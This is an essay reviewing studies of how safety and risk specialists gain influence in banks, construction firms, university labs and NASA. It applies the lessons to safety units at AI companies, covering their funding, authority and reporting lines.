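The bank paid its loan officers according to how much they lent and paid its risk managers a fixed salary. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and software calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and the loan's size as a percentage of the property's value. The loan officer could approve the safer loans alone. For riskier ones, a risk manager in another office read the documents, questioned the loan officer by phone or email, and made the final decision without speaking to the borrower.

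In May 2009 the bank tightened its rules. From then on, a loan for between 90% and 100% of the property's value needed the risk department's approval if the applicant had a rating of 6, 7 or 8, but not if the rating was 5 or better. In the working paper behind the article, Berg reports these default rates within two years of the loan:

| Loans | Who approved them | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| All safer loans | Loan officer alone | 2.81% |
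| All riskier loans | Risk department | 3.18% |
| Rating 5, for 90–100% of the property's value, after May 2009 | Loan officer alone | 4.36% |
| Rating 6, for 90–100% of the property's value, after May 2009 | Risk department | 2.54% |

The first two rows make the risk department look slightly harmful, because the bank sent it the worse applicants. The last two rows compare borrowers on either side of the cut-off. Those rated 6 should default a little more often than those rated 5, but they defaulted much less often. Berg estimates that the risk department's involvement reduced defaults at the cut-off by about 2.8 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds.

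Both groups borrowed from the same bank in the same period, so a difference between careful and careless firms can't explain this. Other borrower and loan characteristics did not jump at the cut-off, and there was no similar drop in defaults before May 2009, while loan officers could still approve both ratings alone. Berg also found that the odds of default fell by almost 60% more for loans that came under the new rule than for loans it did not affect, and that the fall came abruptly around the date of the change.

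Loan officers could still have distorted the comparison by adjusting an applicant's details to avoid the risk department. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found that loan officers did something similar, entering an application several times until it passed. If loan officers adjusted details mostly for weak applicants, defaults would be artificially high among the applications that avoided review. When Berg used the details each loan officer had first entered, the estimated effect shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. An AI company that sends only "high-risk" launches to its safety unit should expect product teams to find ways to describe a launch as low-risk.

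The risk department approved about 80% of the applications it saw. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications and 50 of the borrowers, or 5%, would default. If it approves 800 and halves the default rate to 2.5%, 20 of those borrowers default, so the other 30 must be among the 200 it refuses. The refused group would then have a default rate of 15% over two years, far too high for a bank that earns a margin of about 1% a year. To cut defaults this much by refusals alone, the risk managers would have to be very good at identifying bad loans from paperwork.

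The loan officers may also have changed their own behaviour. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. The church rarely rejected a candidate, he said, because the devil's advocate's presence was enough to make people prepare a proper case. A loan officer who expects questions may likewise ask for better documents or drop a hopeless application. If Berg's comparison is right, a count of refused loans would understate the department's influence. DeYoung (2014), discussing Berg's paper in *Session on "Risk Management"*, found the results large and robust but wanted to know more about what explained them.

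The risk managers could veto loans, had pay that did not depend on lending, and had to review every loan above the cut-off. This combination fits Lawrence and Lorsch's theory well, because the risk managers kept a different goal from the loan officers and the process forced a joint decision. But the bank introduced all three features together for each loan, so Berg couldn't measure how much each contributed. He found the same effect for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, which suggests that the risk managers were not just making up for novices. He attributes the effect to the two groups' opposing incentives, though he did not test what would happen if risk managers also earned a bonus for volume.

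### What safety advisers do on building sites

Most safety advisers have less authority than Berg's risk managers. Cameron, Hare and Duff (2007), in *Superior safety performance*, studied 101 British construction contractors and measured each one's accident rate as reportable accidents per 100,000 site workers per year.

Cameron and colleagues found no correlation between the number of safety staff per worker and accidents. They then weighted the staff by qualifications and experience, and compared the cost of employing them with the firm's turnover. By this measure, firms that spent more had somewhat fewer accidents, but the correlation was only −0.25. The differences were larger when they looked at what safety staff did.

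| Role of the safety staff | Accident rate if yes | Accident rate if no |
|---|---|---|
| At least one can give orders, not only advice | 745 (28 firms) | 1,909 (73 firms) |
| They vet subcontractors | 1,301 (85 firms) | 3,106 (16 firms) |
| They train employees | 1,313 (57 firms) | 1,973 (43 firms) |
| They also handle environmental matters | 1,033 (35 firms) | 1,880 (66 firms) |

*An analysis of safety advisor roles and site safety performance* (Cameron, Hare and Duff, 2013) concluded from the same data that what safety staff do matters more than how many a firm employs. This agrees with the theories of power. A project manager can ignore a third adviser as easily as the first two, but if the adviser vets subcontractors, the manager has to wait for her before work can start. The people who could give orders also held senior positions, so the study cannot separate the effect of that authority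 from the effect of rank.

The study can't separate the effect of either factor from that of firm size. The 23 contractors with a turnover above £100 million had an average accident rate of 618, compared with 2,443 for those below £25 million. If the 28 firms that let safety staff give orders were these 23 and five from the next size group, size alone would give them an average of about 710. That is lower than the 745 in the table, so authority might have had no effect.

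Contractors that used only outside safety consultants had more than twice the accident rate of those with only in-house safety staff. Company size accounted for part of this gap, which was smaller and no longer statistically significant among small contractors.

The objection about careful firms also applies here. Contractors whose clients audited their safety had an accident rate of 721, compared with 1,982 for those whose clients took no interest. A demanding client might persuade a contractor both to promote its safety adviser and to buy better scaffolding. Cameron and colleagues had too few firms to control for all these factors at once, and they measured accidents over only one year. Their most reliable finding is probably that hiring more advisers is not enough.

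### Responsibility compared with training

A firm could try to persuade everyone to care about safety instead of giving safety specialists more standing. Research on workplace diversity is a useful comparison because diversity is also a goal that managers can easily neglect under pressure. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) uses data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to compare three approaches: making particular people responsible for diversity, trying to reduce managers' bias through training and evaluations, and trying to make women and minority workers less isolated.

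Training and evaluations were the least effective at increasing the share of women and black men in management. A follow-up by Kalev and Dobbin, *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, tracked more than 800 firms over three decades. Policies that existed only on paper often backfired, while mentoring, recruitment led by managers, and diversity task forces worked well. One likely reason is that a named person or group checks whether anyone has carried out the plan. Task force members also take its solutions back to their own departments, much as Galbraith's integrating devices are meant to work.

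The long period partly answers the objection about careful firms, because researchers can see whether a workplace changed after it adopted a practice. But a new chief executive might create a task force and promote more women for the same reason. The comparison with safety is also limited, because a diversity manager can count the people in management every year to show whether the numbers have changed, while a safety manager may have nothing comparable to count.

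### Why AI companies cannot copy these studies

Berg's figures imply that about 900 of the bank's mortgages defaulted within two years, so the bank could soon see which decisions had been mistakes. A contractor with 300 site workers and the average accident rate in Cameron's sample would have nearly five reportable accidents a year. These losses are painful, but a firm can survive each one and learn from it.

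An AI company has no such record for the catastrophes its safety unit most wants to prevent. If a serious accident follows only 1% of launches, a comparison of strong and weak safety units would again need about 4,700 launches in each group. With five companies in each group and ten major launches a year at each company, this would take 94 years. The models would change so much in that time that the early results would be of little use for predicting later ones. The first catastrophe might also harm so many people that the lessons from it would not make up for the harm.

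The financial crisis was also a rare disaster, but it hit every bank at about the same time, so Ellul and Yerramilli could compare 72 of them. An accident with one company's AI model would give researchers only one case to study.

An AI company could still run Berg's test on more common harms. It could give every product change a risk score, send those above a cut-off to the safety unit, and compare how many reports of misuse followed changes just above and just below the cut-off. With thousands of changes a year, it might have an answer within months. The result would show whether the unit reduces ordinary misuse, but not whether it would recognize a danger that had never occurred before. Berg's risk managers were good at spotting borrowers who would fall behind on payments, but they might not have foreseen a collapse of the housing market.

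## Field studies and interviews with safety, risk and AI ethics staff

Berg's mortgage figures show that a bank's risk managers reduced defaults, but not what they said to the loan officers. Learning that requires watching specialists at work or asking them about the arguments they won and lost. Studies that do this have covered few organizations and seldom measured harm, but they are the best evidence on how specialists who cannot give orders get other people to change what they do.

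### Specialists who needed the line's goodwill

The sociologist Melville Dalton's *Conflicts Between Staff and Line Managerial Officers* (1950) describes quarrels between staff specialists and line managers in three industrial plants. Dalton was a participant observer, so he saw how the two groups behaved as well as hearing what they said in interviews. The specialists were younger on average and had more formal education. They were employed to produce ideas and wanted the plants to adopt them. Line managers tended to take a new method as a criticism of the old one, and some feared it would expose rule-breaking.

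Winning many of these quarrels could hurt a specialist's career. Specialists needed the approval of line managers to reach the higher staff posts, so an ambitious specialist had to please the people whose work he was supposed to improve. Dalton saw specialists overlook broken rules and help to cover up mistakes in return for cooperation. This fits the prediction that specialists lose their distinct judgement when line managers control their rewards. But the prediction is of a gradual drift that specialists might not notice, whereas Dalton's specialists seem to have known they were making these concessions to get cooperation.

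At a plant that Dalton called Milo, staff officers had the unofficial job of helping senior line executives learn about irregularities in production. A foreman who suspects a specialist of reporting on him will show her as little as possible. A chief executive who uses safety specialists this way may hear about more violations at first but fewer later.

### Two safety groups in the same laboratories

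*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compares two groups of safety specialists at a large university in the eastern United States. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials. The two groups dealt with the same researchers but had very different success with them. Huising shadowed both groups five days a week for four months, then returned several days a month over 22 months. She also held 61 interviews and noted 95 informal conversations. Her comparison uses the 71 laboratories that both groups oversaw.

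The biosafety officers and health physicists had similar qualifications and formal authority. A laboratory needed an internal licence to work with the materials either group oversaw, and the head of each group chaired the committee that approved the work. But the groups had chosen to keep different tasks. The biosafety officers reviewed research plans, gave advice, trained researchers and inspected each laboratory once a year. They left waste, supplies and spill cleanup to contractors, other departments and the laboratories themselves. The health physicists did all of this work for radioactive materials. They carried away waste, delivered containers and wiped floors and sinks to test for contamination.

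Huising calls such chores scut work, a hospital term for menial jobs that don't use a professional's expertise. The chores gave the health physicists a reason to be in every laboratory two or three times a month, where they learned things that were not in any research plan. One of them, who had worked at the university for 40 years, looked for tense faces. Tension could mean that a laboratory was close to a major result, which was when people made mistakes, so he visited it more often. Sociologists had generally thought that professionals protect their status by handing scut work to someone else.

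Being in the laboratories also let the health physicists correct people in private. When one of them found a contaminated needle in the wrong container, the researcher blamed confusing training. The health physicist listened, left her the right container and told her to sort out the waste herself. His group retrained the laboratory staff within a week. The biosafety officers issued formal reprimands for similar mistakes after the annual inspection, although many researchers were confused about the disposal rules.

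The health physicists also did favours for researchers. At a meeting about moving several laboratories, staff spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire outside technicians and consultants for the chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then promised that his explanation would take less than five minutes. He offered to check, pack and move all the radioactive materials if the researchers stopped using them two days before the move. A faculty member thanked him afterwards and became much more welcoming when he visited.

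For decades, none of this seemed to matter. Then federal environmental inspectors worried that nobody at the university could explain how it kept its laboratories within the rules. The university agreed to set up a management system, and its new managers wanted to move routine oversight from the specialists to the academic departments. Researchers who had only complained among themselves could now take their complaints to these managers.

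| | Health physicists | Biosafety officers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual presence in each laboratory | 2 or 3 times a month | Annual inspection and training |
| Complaints from researchers | 7 | 13 |
| Settled inside the laboratory | 7 | 2 |
| Passed up to managers | 0 | 11 |

The managers used the 11 complaints to make the biosafety officers write down their procedures, and then gave much of the oversight to the departments. They transferred the disposal of biologically contaminated needles and glass to the health physicists, who obtained extra staff and money for the work.

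If chance alone had decided which nine of the 20 complaints stayed in the laboratories, those nine would have included all seven about the health physicists about once in 2,150 tries, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But Huising compared only two groups at one university, and they may have differed in other ways. For example, people willing to lie under a laboratory bench to check a drain may also get on better with technicians.

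Health physicists and biosafety officers both required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, and researchers disliked the rule in both cases. The health physicists sympathized but insisted, and checked again over the next few days. Complaints about the biosafety officers' rule reached managers, and the departments' coordinators asked which regulation required it. The officers had based the rule on their professional judgement, not on a regulation, and the university dropped it. An AI company's safety unit may also have many requirements that the law doesn't impose. If engineers don't understand the reasons for them, the first manager who asks for a legal basis may be able to remove them.

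The case supports the prediction that a distinct unit without a working connection to the line has little effect. It complicates the prediction that useful knowledge protects a unit better than rank. Both groups were experts on their hazards, and biological hazards were, if anything, less well understood than radioactive ones. Yet the biosafety officers lost much of their work. They knew less about how each laboratory ran, who was new, and what would make a rule easier to follow. Lawrence and Lorsch's managers may have meant both this practical knowledge and technical expertise when they credited successful integrators with knowledge.

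Strategic contingencies theory explains the result better, because researchers depended on the health physicists for practical help. Unlike an unread safety manual, a blocked move or an overflowing waste bin can stop research. The theory also fits the biosafety officers' later losses, because once they had written down how to set up a laboratory, its manager could largely do without them.

However, Huising measured authority rather than safety, and found no earlier difference between the groups in recorded accidents or failures. The health physicists' private corrections also left no record, which one health physicist described as an advantage because nobody outside the laboratory would learn of the problem. That helps to win trust, but without records, nobody at the university can notice that ten laboratories are making the same mistake. An AI company would have the same difficulty if its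 specialists quietly fixed one team's near miss and never told the others. A specialist could still fix the problem in private but report it without naming the team.

Frequent contact is also expensive. The health physicists inspected laboratories at least once every two weeks, so 100 laboratories would need at least 2,600 visits a year. The biosafety officers could inspect 200 laboratories with 200 visits. Radioactive materials had spread from a few laboratories in 1949 to well over 100, and the health physicists kept doing all the work because the university was willing to pay for it. This lends some support to the prediction that a central unit keeps its influence during growth only if its connections to the line grow too, although the university had decades to adjust.

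In an AI company, the equivalent chores might be repairing a team's broken test environment or sorting out false alarms from a monitoring system. Software agents could probably do much of this more cheaply, but the specialist would lose a reason to talk to the team. Huising adds that the researchers had higher status than the safety specialists, and that expertise alone may be enough when specialists deal with people of lower status. The best-known model developers at an AI company are probably more like the researchers in this respect.

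### Tools that make managers ask for advice

Collecting waste does not give a safety specialist regular access to senior managers, so she needs another way to get it. Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How do risk managers become influential?*, studied how risk managers at two British banks did this over five years. They looked at the risk managers' personal contacts with decision makers and at what they call toolmaking: adopting, using and reworking tools such as reports.

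An earlier study by the same researchers, *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), compares the risk groups of two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had equal influence in theory. In practice, Saxon's group took part in critical work throughout the bank, while few people noticed Anglo's outside its areas of expertise. Saxon's risk managers kept looking for new problems to apply their methods to, and they built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, that spread those methods. They asked business managers to contribute to the tools and made sure that people without their training could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers did only some of these things well.

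A regular report can change a decision before anyone reads it. Suppose a safety unit asks each product head to list their product's three most serious unsolved faults for the chief executive every quarter. The product heads have to find out what the faults are, and they may fix one rather than report it. The safety specialists also have a reason to talk to them regularly, without waiting for a dispute.

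Saxon's risk managers kept control of how their tools were designed and used. The same approach may help a testing unit that would otherwise lose its influence after turning its test into a program. The unit could let engineers run the test but keep the job of revising it and explaining strange results. It would still lose some influence, because engineers would need it less often, but the firm would have safety checks on every version of the product.

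Two banks are too few to show that toolmaking made the difference. Saxon's chief executive might have been more interested in risk, which would have led managers to read whatever the risk group produced. The 2013 article also says that the specialists' role has to suit the bank's strategy and structure, and that two of the four skills may be enough in some situations. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the explanation harder to disprove. A widely read report can also direct attention to the wrong risk, so its popularity is weaker evidence than Berg's count of defaults.

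### Paperwork that does little for safety

Other safety specialists spend their days on documents and gain much less from them. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 middle-ranking and senior safety specialists monthly for six months about what they were doing and why. A researcher inside the organization also spent more than 240 hours observing.

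They sorted the specialists' tasks into four kinds:

- **Physical work** changes the hazard itself, for example by fitting a guard to a machine.
- **Administrative work** maintains procedures and records.
- **Social work** keeps up people's commitment to safety.
- **Demonstrated work** shows others, such as regulators and customers, that the organization takes safety seriously.

The specialists concentrated on administrative, social and demonstrated work, and Provan and colleagues found no work directed at reducing risks to workers. The specialists often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, those objectives took priority.

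Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish the activities a firm carries out in the name of safety from the prevention of injuries, and argue that the activities are mainly a performance. A safety meeting may prevent an accident, but it also reassures people that the firm cares. If managers notice only the reassurance, the meeting can continue for years without preventing anything.

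Two of the researchers had already argued for the conclusion that the fieldwork supports, and the sample was only 12 people. The categories also somewhat undervalue persuasion. A conversation that leads a designer to choose a safer pump could be classed as social work, even if it prevents more injuries than a guard rail would. Still, the choice of categories does not easily explain why the specialists had trouble saying what their own tasks were for.

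Managers' expectations are one likely cause of this pattern. In a 2022 study reviewed by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, van Wassenhove and colleagues found that regulation makes managers keen to demonstrate compliance. Managers convey this priority to safety specialists through instructions, feedback and small signs of approval, and the specialists come to treat demonstrating compliance as their job. Research in Quebec described a related pattern, in which managers regularly asked safety staff about technical details but rarely consulted them before choosing machinery. Safety staff can therefore end up writing procedures for machines they might have advised against buying.

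Andrew Hale, a British safety researcher, warned in 1995 that when specialists coordinate safety tasks because managers lack the time, managers may come to see safety as somebody else's job. A survey of Australian safety specialists published in 2006 found that they spent much more time on protective equipment and procedures than on the design of the work. Specialists can arrange equipment and procedures without asking line managers to change much.

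The health physicists did plenty of work below their qualifications too, but it took them to the hazard and gave researchers something they needed. Filling in forms at a desk may do neither. This complicates the prediction that a safety unit gains influence when it controls something that blocks core work. If a law requires a safety report before every launch, the product head will need the report but may not care what its writers think. The unit could become busier and easier to fund without influencing any more decisions than before.

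### Adviser or police officer

For *Benefactor or burden*, Provan, Dekker and Rae (2018) interviewed safety specialists at an energy company about how they saw their profession. The specialists valued relationships over authority and interpersonal skills over technical knowledge. They considered bureaucracy an obstacle to safety but spent much of their time maintaining it, and they knew that colleagues often saw their work as a distraction.

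The safety specialists that Provan and colleagues interviewed thought that line managers were responsible for safety, so specialists should only advise. They also felt a moral duty to decide what was too dangerous and to say so, which is hard to reconcile with only advising. They could put pressure on a manager by citing the law or company policy, but they expected this to harm the relationship and reduce their influence later.

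An invented example shows how this can lead a sensible person to stay quiet for too long. Suppose a specialist persuades a site manager to fix eight out of ten small hazards a year. If she stops a job against his wishes, he will listen to her only half as often and fix four fewer hazards in the next year. Stopping the job is worth that if it would otherwise kill somebody. But if she thinks there is only a 1% chance of a death, the four hazards he would definitely fix may seem more important. She can reach the same conclusion about 20 different jobs in a row, although the chance that at least one of them will kill someone is about 18%.

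Safety coordinators in Danish construction described a similar conflict between being "the policeman" and "the pleaser". In a later observational study, some coordinators dealt with this by changing roles. They would challenge a dangerous practice, then build an alliance or act as a technical expert, sometimes over the same issue. This takes skill, and a firm that relies on it will get uneven results from specialists with the same job title.

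In a French survey described by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, 45% of safety staff felt isolated in their organization, and only 2.5% felt at ease negotiating with management. A host of Rae and Provan's podcast, The Safety of Work, says that every safety professional he has spoken to has a story of being unable to get people to act, and that such failures can lead to deep guilt and disillusionment. If the people who care most leave first, a safety unit may lose its distinct judgement even if none of its members change their minds.

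### What specialists and managers say works

Most safety specialists still have to persuade others. In *Influencing organizational decision-makers*, Cassandra Madigan, a lecturer in workplace safety at the University of Queensland, Way and colleagues (2020) surveyed 385 safety professionals about the tactics they used and how their attempts turned out. Those who relied on reasoned argument and appeals to values reported more success than those who cited rules or offered something in exchange.

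For *How do safety professionals' influence managers within organizations?* (2021), Madigan, Johnstone and colleagues interviewed 30 safety professionals in Australia and New Zealand. They used the critical incident technique, in which interviewees describe particular events in detail instead of giving general opinions. In *Tactics to influence*, Madigan reports 35 successful attempts to influence managers and 32 unsuccessful ones. The professionals usually began with reasoned argument. If that failed, they most often sought allies, and some cited rules.

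The quality of the argument seemed to matter. Successful attempts more often included a business case or evidence, while failed ones more often included a brief explanation or an unsupported assertion. Many of the professionals prepared by thinking about the manager's pressures and interests. They learned about the business by visiting sites, joining committees with people from other departments, and finding mentors outside safety. This was less dirty work than the health physicists did, but it also depended on spending time with line staff.

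*Differences between managers' and safety professionals' perceptions of upwards influence attempts* (Madigan, Way and colleagues, 2022) compares answers from 145 managers with the earlier survey. The managers broadly agreed with the specialists about argument and rules, and they also linked personal appeals with ineffective influence. One of the researchers told Safety+Health's *On Research* that both groups described citing rules as common.

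That is hard to reconcile with the 30 interviews, in which two-thirds of the professionals did not mention citing rules in any of their stories. Perhaps they use rules for small, routine requests but recalled larger ones in the interviews. They may also prefer to tell stories in which they won by being right. Either way, the stories are not a representative sample of specialists' work over a year.

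The survey's result on exchange also seems to conflict with Huising's study of laboratories, where favours were very useful. An open bargain, such as offering to shorten a form if the manager buys a guard, may look improper when the subject is safety. The health physicists usually did favours without asking for anything in return. A professor who had borrowed their laboratory space later gave them useful information about his department, without ever knowing how much it helped them. A questionnaire on deliberate tactics could easily miss this kind of exchange.

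There is a more serious problem with the finding that persuasion beats rules. Specialists often try argument first and turn to rules when a manager has already refused, so rules get the harder cases. Suppose specialists make 80 cheap requests and 20 expensive ones in a year, and cite a rule whenever argument fails:

| Request | Argued first | Managers agreed | Then cited a rule | Managers agreed |
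|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 80 | 72 (90%) | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| Expensive | 20 | 4 (20%) | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 76 (76%) | 24 | 12 (50%) |

In this invented example, argument succeeds 76% of the time overall, compared with 50% for rules. But for expensive requests, rules succeed more than twice as often as argument, even though the managers have already heard the argument and rejected it. Madigan's finding that rules worked better as a follow-up is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

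The survey compares people rather than single requests, and it has a related weakness. Managers and specialists both thought that command-and-control management led specialists to use harder tactics. A specialist with a stubborn boss would then cite more rules and also fail more often, even if citing rules didn't cause the failures. The managers' ratings don't remove this doubt, because a manager may prefer to believe that a good argument convinced him even if he was also thinking about a possible prosecution.

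Formal authority can help staff make an argument even when nobody mentions it, because it may be the reason a manager agrees to meet them. In Berg's study, loan officers had to answer the risk managers' questions because the risk managers could refuse the loan. The health physicists were friendly about the door rule, but they also reminded researchers that it was a condition of using radioactive material. Daudigeos found that safety specialists at a French construction company built links with regulators and with specialists at other companies, whose support made the safety specialists' proposals harder to dismiss.

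Most requests in this research were probably for things a manager could afford, such as equipment or support for a new program. The Friday launch is different because a two-week delay has an obvious cost, and there may be no convincing business case for it if the fault would mainly hurt people who are not customers. The Danish researchers Hasle and Sørensen argue that decision makers may resist a solution that disrupts production even when they understand the danger. A safety specialist should still bring good evidence to the chief executive on Wednesday, but a firm shouldn't expect it to replace a right to stop the launch.

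The broader evidence on safety specialists is also limited. INSHPO, an international network of safety practitioners' organizations, found that only two of the 58 articles in its review reached the highest level of evidence. Both linked qualified in-house safety staff in construction with fewer deaths and injuries, but neither finding shows which argument a specialist should use.

### Responsible-AI staff before the frontier safety frameworks

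Technology companies had their own specialists with much responsibility and little authority before most of them set up units for catastrophic risk. These employees worked on what companies called responsible AI or AI ethics, including preventing unfair treatment of some groups of users. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed people doing this work in industry and described companies that acted mainly in response to outside pressure, with unclear accountability and incentives that discouraged the work.

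This agrees with Child's view that managers decide which uncertainties matter. The specialists gained attention when press coverage of a biased product put the company's reputation at risk, even though the bias was already a problem. Their influence could fade once the coverage ended, unless they had used that time to obtain a budget or a permanent place in product reviews.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their companies had ethics policies, but these often had little connection with what product teams did. The workers struggled to get attention in organizations built around product launches, and they found it hard to express ethical harm in numbers. Product teams had numerical targets and rewards for meeting them, and a product head could show that a feature would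 bring in more users. Saxon's risk managers would probably have tried to build a measure of harm, though a company can easily start to manage the measure instead of the harm.

Frequent reorganizations also made the ethics workers' jobs harder, because they lost the contacts and knowledge they relied on. If a specialist needs four months to learn how a product team works and whom to trust, and the company reorganizes its teams every six months, she has two useful months in every six. The health physicists, by contrast, worked with the same laboratories for decades, even though individual researchers came and went. This supports the prediction about fast growth. A company can also weaken its safety unit by moving engineers around, even if it hires enough specialists to keep up with the number of engineers.

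The ethics workers therefore relied on personal persuasion, and Ali and colleagues found that they took considerable personal risks when they raised problems, especially if they came from marginalized backgrounds. A worker who delayed a launch could damage her standing with colleagues whose help she would need later, while the benefit went to users who wouldn't know about her work.

Both studies appeared before OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their written frameworks for severe risks in late 2023. They describe a period when many specialists had no fixed role in launch decisions, and most of the harms they worked on were smaller and more familiar than those in the frameworks. A required safety assessment could reduce the personal risk of reporting a serious fault, because the specialist would be doing a task the company gave her rather than choosing to cause trouble. It would protect her less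 if the product head also helped decide her next promotion.

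## Accident investigations: NASA, BP and Boeing

Accident investigators can obtain evidence that survey researchers rarely see. They read emails and logs, listen to recordings of meetings, and question everyone who attended, so they can reconstruct a single decision, including what the safety staff knew and whether they spoke up. People also wrote those emails before they knew the outcome, whereas a specialist who describes an old argument in an interview usually knows who was right.

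After disasters at NASA, BP and Boeing, investigators criticized the place of safety or engineering specialists in the organization. All three organizations then changed whom those specialists reported to, so the cases also give some evidence of the effects such a change can have.

### Who paid for safety at NASA

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. When Columbia returned sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

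NASA's safety function looked strong on paper. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate stating that a shuttle was ready to fly, which gave it something like concurrent authority. NASA also told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem.

But the Shuttle program paid for most of its own safety oversight and decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety departments at NASA's space centres. The program was these departments' main customer, so they had a reason not to annoy it. The program manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had only one person on staff for safety.

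NASA's organization chart showed dual reporting, but at the Johnson Space Center in Houston both lines ran through one division chief, who represented the centre, the Shuttle program and headquarters on safety. He organized the pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the program, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

The program could also waive its own technical requirements. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

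After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office within months, but its head did not command the safety staff at the centres, whose funding still came mostly from the programs they checked. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA did not change the funding. An organization can apparently satisfy a recommendation for an independent safety unit by creating a new title without changing how the safety staff are funded.

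### What the safety staff did about the foam

Engineers reviewing the launch film the next day saw the foam strike and were alarmed by its size. The Debris Assessment Team began to estimate the damage with a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was meant for. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers thought the estimate was too high, but to be sure they wanted pictures of the wing, which the military could have taken.

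The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures. Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, had already got the Defense Department to start looking for suitable equipment when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, stopped the search on January 22. Ham had asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and the managers said no.

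The engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need" by proving that the wing might be badly damaged, which was what they wanted the pictures for. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads.

Safety staff sat in on the Debris Assessment Team, the engineering support room and the management team. They mentioned the foam only twice in their log during the mission. The second time, on January 28, a safety contractor asked whether any safety staff had been involved in the decision that the strike was harmless. The matter was settled when he learned that one had been and agreed with the analysis.

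Michael Card, a manager in the headquarters safety office, raised the question of pictures on January 22 with a safety manager at Johnson, who did nothing, and with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, who deferred to the shuttle managers. A week later Card spoke to the head of space flight about an offer of help from the military. The head of space flight would accept it only if it did not interfere with the mission, and the military took no pictures.

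The safety staff made hardly any argument about the foam. Yet they attended every important meeting, so a survey that counted committee seats would have given them a high score for influence.

The Board blamed this silence on the safety staff's financial dependence on the program and their lack of technical resources. The lack of resources probably explains more of the silence than fear for anyone's budget. O'Connor worked at headquarters and answered to NASA's administrator, so the Shuttle program did not pay him, but he deferred anyway. His office had no analysis of its own to set against the program's, and the Board observed that the other side almost always had more information in meetings. Years of tight budgets were one reason the safety staff had so little analysis to offer.

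The engineers' independence also caused a problem. Rocha belonged to Johnson's engineering department, outside the Shuttle program, and the team sent its formal request for pictures through that department instead of through the mission's managers. The managers therefore took it for an engineer's wish rather than something the mission needed. The separate reporting line gave the engineers somewhere to take their concern but didn't bring it to the people making the decision, which Lawrence and Lorsch would have called differentiation without integration.

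### NASA's changes after Columbia

The Board proposed moving some decisions from the program to an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them. It would also verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board separately recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own budget and command of the shuttle's safety staff.

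The new authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies. How events were classified had mattered a great deal in October 2002, three months before Columbia's launch, when foam from the same part of the tank hit another shuttle's booster. The program had always classified the loss of this foam as an anomaly, but this time it recorded only an "action", due after the next launch. If someone outside the program had made that decision, the program might have had to explain the foam before flying again. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by the aviation journalist Warwick, said the program "should not be deciding its own margins".

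The Board's model was the US Navy, where the managers who build and run the vessels do not control the safety requirements for submarines and reactors. The Navy had operated its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. A commentator in SpaceNews objected that NASA is not the nuclear Navy, and that refocusing it on safety alone would damage the research and industrial abilities that made it successful. The objection has some merit, because the Navy runs many similar reactors for decades, while NASA builds a few unusual spacecraft.

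The Board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The difference cannot all be credited to independent checking, because the two groups may have used different rockets and the Air Force could probably spend more on each one.

NASA first dealt with the shortage of independent analysis. Its 2004 plan included an Engineering and Safety Center that could run its own tests and reviews. The agency then gave named experts "technical warrants", which put them in charge of the requirements for a particular system or engineering field. Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) lists this independently funded authority among NASA's reforms and describes its purpose as instilling an engineering "conscience". Warrant holders did not report to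 program managers and had equal authority to them on matters of human safety. Disputes went to headquarters.

Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported private grumbling about how long it was taking to evaluate risks before the next shuttle flight. Wayne Hale, who by then had Ham's old job, praised the warrant holders' independence. The grumbling may be better evidence of influence than Hale's praise, because people seldom complain about how long reviewers take if they can ignore them. But a review can be slow without changing anything.

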